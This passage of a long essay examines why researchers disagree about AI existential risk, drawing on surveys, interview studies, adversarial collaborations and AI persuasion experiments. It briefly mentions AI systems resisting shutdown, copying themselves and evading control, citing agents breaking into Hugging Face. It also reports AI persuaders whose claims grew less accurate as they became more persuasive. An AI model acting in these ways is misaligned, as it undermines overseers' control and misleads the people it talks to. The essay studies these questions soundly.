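Hayes is one case. The best data on how many experts lack the background come from a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or had published on it. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 1,090, 111 (about 10%) responded. Among respondents who gave their occupation, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

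Field asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which understates how many had. A third of respondents had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, the general question of how to make AI systems do what people want.

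People who don't know a term may still know the idea behind it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is a large part of what the term means. Experts also have gaps in their own subject. About four in ten were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard but fairly specialised tool in machine learning, and this doesn't make their opinions about machine learning worthless.

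Field found that respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Squaring it shows that familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, though Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong. If all 111 people answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.05 and −0.40.

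A handful of people may also be producing most of the correlation. Every average Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated his statements. Those seven disagreed strongly that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they scored between 3 and 3.5 out of 4 for knowledge of instrumental convergence while everyone else averaged about 1.1, the spread of answers Field reports means that those seven alone would produce a correlation between −0.15 and −0.2. This would be true even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else's answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

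Safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning, especially its more advanced ideas. Sceptics might cite this in support of the charge that risk theorists make claims about engineering outside their expertise, but this result too comes from very few people, most of them from one programme.

Other comparisons show the same pattern as the correlation. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The better-informed group contained perhaps 20 to 25 people, so 15% of it is three or four people.

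Field also tested whether brief reading would change respondents' minds. He randomly gave each of them one of four texts that took less than five minutes to read. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people who read a warning reacted much like those who read the WIRED article.

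Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text. Simply comparing the ratings of two groups that size after reading can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on a five-point scale. Five minutes of reading would rarely have such a large effect on anyone, so the result is consistent with short readings having either no influence or a modest one.

Some of the written comments are more informative than the averages. One respondent compared a reading's extrapolation to the old argument that a computer with as many transistors as the brain has neurons must think like a person. Another pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking for ever, they would end up smaller than the smallest length physics allows. Anyone can assess these comments without knowing whether the respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. Both are objections to a forecast about how fast AI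 will improve, a subject on which engineers have plenty of evidence.

### Learning or selection

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. A selection effect could produce the same pattern if people who already find AI risk plausible are more likely to study it.

Selection alone can make belief in AI risk much more common among people who have studied it, even if studying it changes nobody's mind. For example, 1,000 AI researchers might hear about the idea for ten minutes, and 100 might find it plausible while 900 find it silly. If 30 of the 100 and only 9 of the 900 go on to study it for a year, and nobody changes their mind, then 30 of the 39 who studied it (77%) will believe in the risk, compared with 7% of those who didn't. An outsider who saw only those two percentages might well conclude that the arguments were overwhelming.

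Philosophers have long argued about a real case like this. In a 2009 survey, about 73% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion about 72% accepted or leaned towards theism. A writer on the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that the specialists understood the arguments for God best because they had studied them in depth, and that other philosophers were therefore overconfident in atheism. Proponents of AI risk explain surveys of AI researchers in the same way. Atheists tend to reply that religious people are more likely to take up the philosophy of religion.

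De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and what they believed. She concluded that upbringing and other influences with no bearing on the truth shape their philosophical attitudes. She suspects that her respondents, who were describing themselves, missed some of these influences. She also cites studies in which theists responded better to arguments for God's existence, and atheists to arguments against it. Upbringing and argument could both play a part, since a religious upbringing might lead people into a subject whose arguments then strengthen or weaken their faith.

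Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* also gives some evidence about how often philosophers change their minds. It put 100 questions to 1,785 philosophers, some of whom had answered 30 of them in 2009. Among those who took part both times, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. If professional study regularly changed people's views, one might expect larger changes over eleven years. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in these figures, and most of these philosophers had chosen their specialities long before 2009.

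Sempere applies the idea of selection to arguments as well as people. He says a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has spent as long looking for arguments that it isn't. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics. Someone who hears the case and thinks it is nonsense moves on, so the only people who work on the subject full-time are those who found it convincing. They have an answer to every common objection, and their critics haven't heard of half of those answers. The forecaster thought that if the people who dismissed the case had to spend years working on their objections, the opposing case might be much more competitive.

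Winning most of the arguments is weak evidence when one side has done nearly all the preparation, but such an imbalance doesn't show that the larger side is wrong. The same forecaster remembered similar collections of ready-made answers defending evolution, which is true. Someone answering Sempere thought sceptics might even have put in more effort, but of a shallower kind, enough to win a casual argument at work or fill an opinion column.

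Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI-risk researchers live, often become more worried. He thinks social pressure explains much of this, because people are more likely to adopt all sorts of beliefs, true or not, when they leave their usual surroundings. They might also have learned something from the people they met. Sempere still took the risk seriously, putting the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%, and he worried that he might have argued himself into a position where no direct argument could change his mind.

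Kruel took a survey of LessWrong's readers as a reason to doubt that reading the rest of the Sequences would change his mind. In the survey, 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% named unfriendly AI as the most fearsome existential risk. Both percentages cover all respondents, so they don't show how many of those who had read that much were worried. Still, even if everyone who named AI had read that much, they would make up at most 43% (16.5/38.5) of that group, so at least 57% of it must have given some other answer. A commenter objected that someone can think AI very dangerous and pandemics worse. That commenter had not put AI first either, but did not share Kruel's attitude.

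Kruel asked the commenter who said that the Sequences had changed their mind which essays had done it. The commenter went through the list and was surprised to find none that seemed likely to have done so. They said that perhaps their view of the world had changed gradually, or perhaps they had realised that the writer was very smart and believed it. If they changed their mind because Yudkowsky was smart and believed it, they were deferring to him, and their change of mind is not much evidence for what Kruel would have found in the essays.

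### A study that could separate them

To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to decide at random who studies the subject. They could recruit AI researchers who know little about AI risk, record their views, and pay them to take a 20-hour course. One group would study the case for AI risk, another the best case against it, and a third something unrelated, such as computer security. Six months later, everyone would answer the same questions again and take a test of whether they had understood the arguments, since a person can understand an argument and still reject it.

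Some people would drop out, probably those who found the course least convincing. Comparing only the people who finished would reintroduce selection bias, so the researchers would have to follow up everyone they had assigned, including those who quit. Suppose 60% of the people assigned to the course on AI risk finish it, and the whole group's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises by 6 percentage points more than that of the group that studied security. If the course had no effect on those who dropped out, it raised the estimates of those who finished by an average of 6/0.6, or 10 points.

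The study would have to be much bigger than Field's. Opinions in his survey had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 points, each group would need about

15.7 × (1.2/0.3)² ≈ 250 people.

Three groups would require 750 people studying for 20 hours each, or 15,000 hours in total, which may be why nobody seems to have run the experiment. An easier study could ask every new doctoral student in machine learning for their opinion of AI risk, then check a few years later who had gone into safety research. If those who did were already far more worried than their classmates when they started, selection would explain much of their concern.

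Even the expensive version would show only that the arguments persuade people, and wrong arguments can do that too, as Velikovsky's did with Scott Alexander. The course on the case against AI risk would help a little. If each group then took the other's course, the researchers could see whether people reached the same view regardless of which course they took first. Better still, they could ask everyone to predict things that will become known within a year or two, such as whether AI agents will pass a particular test. If studying AI risk made people's predictions more accurate, that would be a reason to discount the objections of those who hadn't studied it.

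### "No good critics"

After a talk in which Ben Garfinkel questioned some of the usual arguments about AI, a LessWrong commenter wrote, "We have no good critics." The commenter knew of nobody both qualified to refute the case for AI risk and seriously invested in doing so. Machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun dismissed the arguments as obviously wrong and did not think it worth their time to do more.

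Another reader asked when a lack of knowledgeable critics becomes evidence that a position is right. Someone answered that it depends on how many people would have noticed a mistake. Millions of people rely on 2 + 2 = 4, so the lack of a good argument against it is strong evidence that it is true. Few people had looked hard at the case for AI risk, so there could easily have been a good argument against it that nobody had written down.

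Good critics can also change their minds, as Holden Karnofsky did, according to someone who replied to the commenter. A shortage of informed critics would be a point in favour of the arguments if it arose because critics who study the subject closely tend to be persuaded, but there would be the same shortage if they tended to get bored and leave.

One participant wanted critics who would stay in the debate long term and expect to defend or revise their criticism after people replied. Another, who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces about AI doom, said it was frustratingly hard to get any counter-criticism at all. The first then admitted to having read little of the sceptic's work, and later found a comment they had left on it apologising for not commenting more. The lack of sustained debate was therefore partly a lack of replies to sceptics.

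There are more informed critics now. *against doom and pause ai* is an annotated list of sceptical writing that includes essays by Beren Millidge and by 1a3orn, who noticed that Max Harms and Bentham's Bulldog were using "RLHF" to mean different things. The compiler tried to include only criticisms that don't overlap much and that would considerably strengthen the case for doom if refuted, so the result is very close to a list of cruxes.

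Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are the most prominent example. Narayanan and Kapoor published their general case in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *AI as Normal Technology*. Its first footnote cites the Bostrom paper that Pei Wang could not get hold of. In May 2026 they and three colleagues published *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which checks a striking claim about AI agents. In November, with Bommasani, they announced a non-profit whose research will include regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research. They say they take that possibility seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. They will repeat the tests on newer systems, which commits them to finding out in public whether they were wrong.

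They fit the commenter's description of a good critic in most respects, but they are not really trying to refute the case for AI risk. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and want a broad set of defences against its dangers. They mainly dispute that a superintelligence would overcome everything that slows change, such as regulation and organisational habits. This is a strong objection to predictions that AI will cure nearly all diseases within a few years, because new drugs have to go through clinical trials. The objection is less reassuring about an AI that breaks rules, since the agents that got into Hugging Face did not have to wait for approval.

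## Whether long conversations change minds

Field's respondents read for less than five minutes, and Muehlhauser and Wang stopped after eight messages, so neither case is much of a test of patient explanation. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, came closer to testing it in February and March 2022 by talking to 97 AI researchers individually for 40 to 60 minutes each.

### Ninety-seven interviews

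Gates found 92 of the researchers through papers they had submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked when they expected very general AI, if ever, and then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is part of instrumental convergence. The interviewees said what they thought of each argument and why, and were fairly evenly split on both.

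Gates asked 58 of the interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said they had. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 interviewees, and 82 replied. In their replies, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

These figures probably overstate how often the conversations changed minds. Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their mind if it seemed very unlikely, especially if they seemed frustrated, and asked the question regularly only in later interviews. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their mind, the share would be 25% instead of 41%. The follow-up had an excellent response rate, but it came from the interviewer and asked only for a yes or a no. A yes to "a lasting effect on your beliefs" could mean that someone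 had begun to fear extinction or had become more convinced that the worriers are wrong. There was also no comparison group, though ChatGPT's release can't explain the answers because it came after the follow-up.

Some of the changes may also have been small. Thirty interviewees said at some point that general AI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might happen. Four of those nine put it more than 200 years away.

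Even so, changing a mind seems to take little time. At 50 minutes each, the conversations with the 86 people took about 72 hours, and about 42 of them reported a lasting effect, which is 1.7 hours per person affected. If finding people, arranging calls and writing to them afterwards added two hours per interview, the total would be nearly 6 hours per lasting effect and about 20 hours per new action at work. If only half of the reported effects were real changes towards taking the risk more seriously, the 6 hours would become about 12.

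Answering the well-known critic in the earlier example took 10 hours and had a 2% chance of changing the critic's mind, which works out to 500 hours per changed mind. That figure was invented, but Gates's interviewees did differ from such a critic in important ways. They had agreed to spend most of an hour on the subject, and few had a public position to defend.

The arithmetic of long chains seemed to be a reason for choosing listeners carefully, but Gates mostly failed to find ways to do this. Interviewees' forecasts for general AI and their sympathy for the two arguments didn't predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect. The only predictor reported here was whether they said at the time that they had changed their mind, which had a correlation of 0.49 with a lasting effect. So an explainer might do better to have one conversation each with many people, and a second only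 with those who say the first changed their mind.

Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), an introduction to eleven of the interviews, compares them to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, apart from the quality of the arguments. It probably helped that Gates was friendly, knew the subject and had a Stanford job. The eleven researchers were also paid. Gates warns that people with established careers have more worked-out views of the world, so changing their minds takes more of a dialogue than with younger people. Gates also reports learning a lot about gaps in their own understanding, a benefit that people who limit their replies are likely to overlook.

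### Eight weeks of argument

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer study with people who already knew they disagreed. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

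The organisers gave the sceptics a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk, and held three question-and-answer sessions for them with experts. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. Moderators stepped in when the online discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so the group probably put in about 1,200 hours.

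The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

Argument doesn't seem to explain even that much change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. One person had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, which is closer to being persuaded. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo.

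The two projects measured different things, so this result isn't directly comparable with Gates's, though it looks far worse. Fifteen of the Institute's 22 participants revised their forecasts for a reason other than correcting a typing error. If asked whether the project had affected their beliefs, perhaps more than half would have said yes, as with Gates's interviewees. The Institute's figures show that many people can change their beliefs without the two sides getting much closer together.

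Scientists who have worked with their opponents on other subjects report something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to count as either. They rarely abandoned a theory, but some had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did.

The choice of participants also made agreement less likely. The sceptics came from an earlier tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments. The organisers picked people who still put the risk of extinction below 1%. This excluded anyone whom a few months of argument could easily move, whereas most of Gates's interviewees had never had a conversation like their interview. Both results would make sense if people change their views mostly in the first hour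 of discussion and very little over the next eighty.

### Missing background or different worldviews

After the tournament, Scott Alexander and others suggested that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking both the sceptics and the concerned group to write down the best arguments on each side. The two groups gave much the same arguments for worry, including instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the pressure on companies to cut corners. Their arguments against worry were just as similar.

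A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), a summary of the project, noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was the mirror image, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The choice between these framings can matter more than any single step. If five things each have an 80% chance of happening, the risk is about 33% when catastrophe needs all five and about 67% when survival does. Either group could be using the wrong framing, even if the sceptics could recite every argument on the concerned group's list.

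The sceptics accepted a surprising amount of the case, so they did not think the whole idea was ludicrous. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the death of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group gave 40%. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

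The two groups seem to have disagreed because they had different expectations about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

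One commenter suggested that this last difference might not be a matter of temperament. Anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another reader agreed but thought this was no excuse, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader also thought that failing to change the minds of smart people with good forecasting records was an extremely strong sign that the argument wasn't good enough. The point has some merit, but those records mostly concern questions settled within two years.

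*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast have said about AI risk, similarly traces the disagreement to forecasts, models of cause and effect, and ideas about intelligence and control, more than to moral values. If that is right, appealing to a sceptic's concern for future generations would not address the main source of disagreement. Several of the Institute's sceptics were already concerned. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Raising that person's forecast to 25% would take enormous effort and might not change which policies they supported.

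### Looking for a crux

The project mainly looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. Of the 33 that reached the forecasting stage, the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

A typical pair shows how little even this question would do. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would widen to about 30. If it didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so the gap they should expect is

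0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is only about one point less than before, and the whole improvement comes from the case where nothing alarming happens and Yael relaxes.

Blake was unusually hard to persuade. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if METR had found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. People with very low forecasts almost have to think a large increase is unlikely. If someone at 0.1% thought there was a chance q of soon being at 1% or higher, then q × 1% could not be more than 0.1%, so q could be at most 10%. A sceptic who doesn't expect to change their mind may therefore be consistent, and so may someone who is nearly certain of doom.

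Both groups also cared a great deal about what their own side thought. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics would respond most to other superforecasters becoming more worried. They may have been deferring to their friends, or assuming that people whose judgement they trusted would change their minds only for a good reason. Either way, a proponent who wants to persuade a group of sceptics might do better to spend eighty hours on the person they trust most than one hour on each of eighty people.

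### Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

Yudkowsky had a more pessimistic explanation for failures of this kind. In September 2021 he discussed AI risk at length with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who already took it seriously. They disagreed about consequentialism, by which Yudkowsky meant steering towards outcomes. Yudkowsky thought he could see this structure in almost any competent behaviour after looking at it for a few seconds. He said other people noticed it only when somebody was consciously thinking about consequences, and he called the difference "a very large conceptual gap".

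Ngo asked what a human being's utility function would be about. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Yudkowsky answered that to grasp the idea as he did, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". His best suggestion was to take an agent whose choices seemed to break the rules of expected utility, work out how to drain money from it, and repeat this a few dozen times. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the item it started with and less money.

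Practice of this kind could well teach something that explanation can't, as it does in mathematics. But if understanding depends on exercises that even the teacher can't specify, nobody can tell whether a critic has failed to understand or has understood and disagreed. Ngo's objection was fairly clear without the exercises. He thought that powerful abstractions become less reliable when applied to a messy world, and that this had already happened to Yudkowsky's early arguments about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky partly agreed, conceding that he had missed the possibility that AI could become powerful in a more boring way, by using far more computing power.

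Some of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky was misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had said that people should hold their minds open for a miracle. Ngo hadn't read this as practical advice, because he took a miracle to be something with a negligible chance of happening. Yudkowsky meant a surprise worth preparing for, though he put the chance of being saved by one below 10%. After a few messages, Ngo said he was much less sure how far they disagreed. Yudkowsky also complained that Ngo's summaries treated whatever point an earlier opponent had got stuck on as the centre of Yudkowsky's worldview. Anyone who has read many replies to sceptics could make the same mistake, because explainers write most about the steps that cause the most trouble.

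Missing background is much less likely to explain the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback, expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He thought world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought growth could stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

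Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of any technology usually comes first and has a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano had already considered chimpanzees, and had argued that evolution wasn't selecting for a useful general intelligence, whereas AI companies are trying to build one, so progress in AI should be smoother. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the most relevant example. Two people can argue like this for a long time without either learning a new concept, because they disagree about which past cases the future will resemble. The Institute's two groups disagreed in the same way over slow change and extinct mammals.

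### AI systems as explainers

All these conversations took up experts' time. An AI system could hold them with much less of their time, and experiments suggest it would be good at persuading people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. One of the models, GPT-4o, moved people's views about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

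Giving the models information about the person beforehand added less than half a point on average. This is compatible with Gates's view that changing minds takes effort directed at the individual, since a conversation already lets the explainer respond to what the listener has just said.

AI is also more persuasive than very skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the view being argued for, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

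The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People who explain AI risk for a living may therefore learn less about rhetoric from AI than they hope.

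Nearly all of this research concerns political issues such as immigration or taxes, on which most people already have some opinion and all the concepts they need. A sceptic who rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence is in a different position. The closest exception is work on conspiracy theories, which many people had thought evidence could not shift. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which conversations with an AI lastingly weakened such beliefs, and reports that these conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. An AI can answer a claim about a past event with facts about that event, but there are no such facts about what a superintelligence will do.

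People can also be persuaded without becoming better informed. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose which view the AI defended. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive, and with that instruction one model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Yet the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes can't check them, and is in much the same position as Scott Alexander reading Velikovsky. After eighty hours, by contrast, the Institute's sceptics could state the other side's case well and still rejected it. They were the better informed of the two groups, but would count as failures in a study that measured only changes of opinion.

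It is also unclear whether a change of opinion leads to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still increased them. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

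The researchers compared 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. Signing a petition is also much easier than changing one's research. Still, Gates similarly noticed that none of the interviewees who later did something new at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Someone who wants a sceptical professor to support safety research may need to do more than win the argument, and may get more support from a colleague who was already half convinced.

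### What events can do

When Ngo asked how far Christiano's arguments had changed Yudkowsky's views on how AI would develop, Yudkowsky said he didn't remember them changing his views at all. He said his views had changed a lot because of events such as the rise of deep learning and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human.

Hinton and Bengio describe similar changes of mind. Hinton said in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. The new language models had impressed him, and he had come to suspect that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because copies of a model can share what each has learned. Bengio wrote the same year that he had expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but after ChatGPT he thought it might take only a few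 years or a couple of decades. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could be harmful.

Both men already understood machine learning, and Bengio had known about the arguments for AI risk for years. The new systems made it vivid that very capable machines might arrive soon, which is one step in the argument, and a danger that had seemed remote became urgent. In the earlier ten-step example, if events make four of the steps obvious, the chance of accepting all ten rises from 11% to 26%. Rephrasing the argument is unlikely to help as much with someone who doubts theory on principle.

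Many sceptics have asked for this kind of evidence. Some of Gates's interviewees who weren't interested in working on alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems, and the Institute's sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in can replace several steps of theory about how an AI might do harm that nobody asked for.

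But people can draw different conclusions from the same events. Recent language models alarmed Hinton and Bengio but not Yann LeCun. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same problem when they asked what people would conclude if METR reported that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. One sceptic said that the abilities might be very weak and that the news would lead people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried, because somebody would have caught the problem in time. Waiting for events to change minds is also risky, because the first convincing one might be a disaster.

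It helps if people say beforehand what they expect. In their 2021 discussions, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted the same achievement for 2035, and the experts for 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts followed from their models of AI progress, then by Bayes' rule the result should at least double anyone's odds on Yudkowsky's model over Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had thought it at least twice as likely. Someone who had thought Christiano's model four times as likely as Yudkowsky's could still think it up to twice as likely afterwards.

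## What replies and silence do to onlookers

Eighty hours of argument barely changed the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, but replying to a critic who never changes their mind may still be worthwhile, because other people are listening. One self-described complete layperson wrote on LessWrong that the subject was confusing. Some very smart people, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, seemed to think the risk was basically zero, while others were very worried. Every argument the layperson met, for or against, had failed to convince somebody who knew far more about AI, so the layperson suspected that any of the arguments might be flawed and wanted someone to explain why the experts disagreed.

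Someone who worked in AI offered to talk it over privately and listed nineteen objections they had heard, adding that many were good arguments but all were wrong. They said almost nothing about why the objections were wrong. Someone else pointed out that smart people often believe silly things for silly reasons. The layperson replied that this didn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the silly belief was that AI is dangerous or that it isn't.

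The same person more usefully suggested asking Yudkowsky what is wrong with LeCun's arguments rather than why LeCun disagrees, since the second question mostly invites guesses about LeCun's psychology.

If nobody answers an objection, an onlooker who can't judge it has to decide what the silence means. Suppose people with a good answer stay silent 60% of the time because they are busy, and people without one stay silent 90% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that a good answer exists by 0.6/0.9, which lowers an onlooker's confidence from 50% to 40%. If people with good answers are busier and stay silent 85% of the time, the onlooker's confidence should only fall to about 49%. But someone new to the field doesn't know how busy they are, and may take silence as a worse sign than it is.

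### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an audience's opinions changed over about an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at understanding what people value. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

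Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. The changes depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject (one person, who had heard nothing, is left out here):

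| Heard about AI risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the averages use the midpoint of each range. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard only a little raised their answers by about 20 points each. In the middle of the scale, that is a move of one range, for example from "roughly a coin flip" to "more likely than not".

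Only ten people described themselves as experts, so the 20% who went down were two people. None of the ten went up, but there would be an 8% chance of that even if experts were as likely to go up as people who had heard a great deal. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more of the counterarguments, and they call this finding tentative.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was 50% before anyone spoke, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 to a similar question that didn't mention unimpeded companies. So the study is weak evidence of how a sceptical audience would react. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who answered both, the true effect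 was smaller. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares describe most of these weaknesses themselves, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat the study, preferably with a comparison group and a follow-up survey some months later.

The study also didn't test whether the newcomers had understood the argument. Their confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. But the listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment were just as confident when they had misunderstood a sentence. A better test would have been to ask people to explain why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, and to give the best objection they had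 heard that evening.

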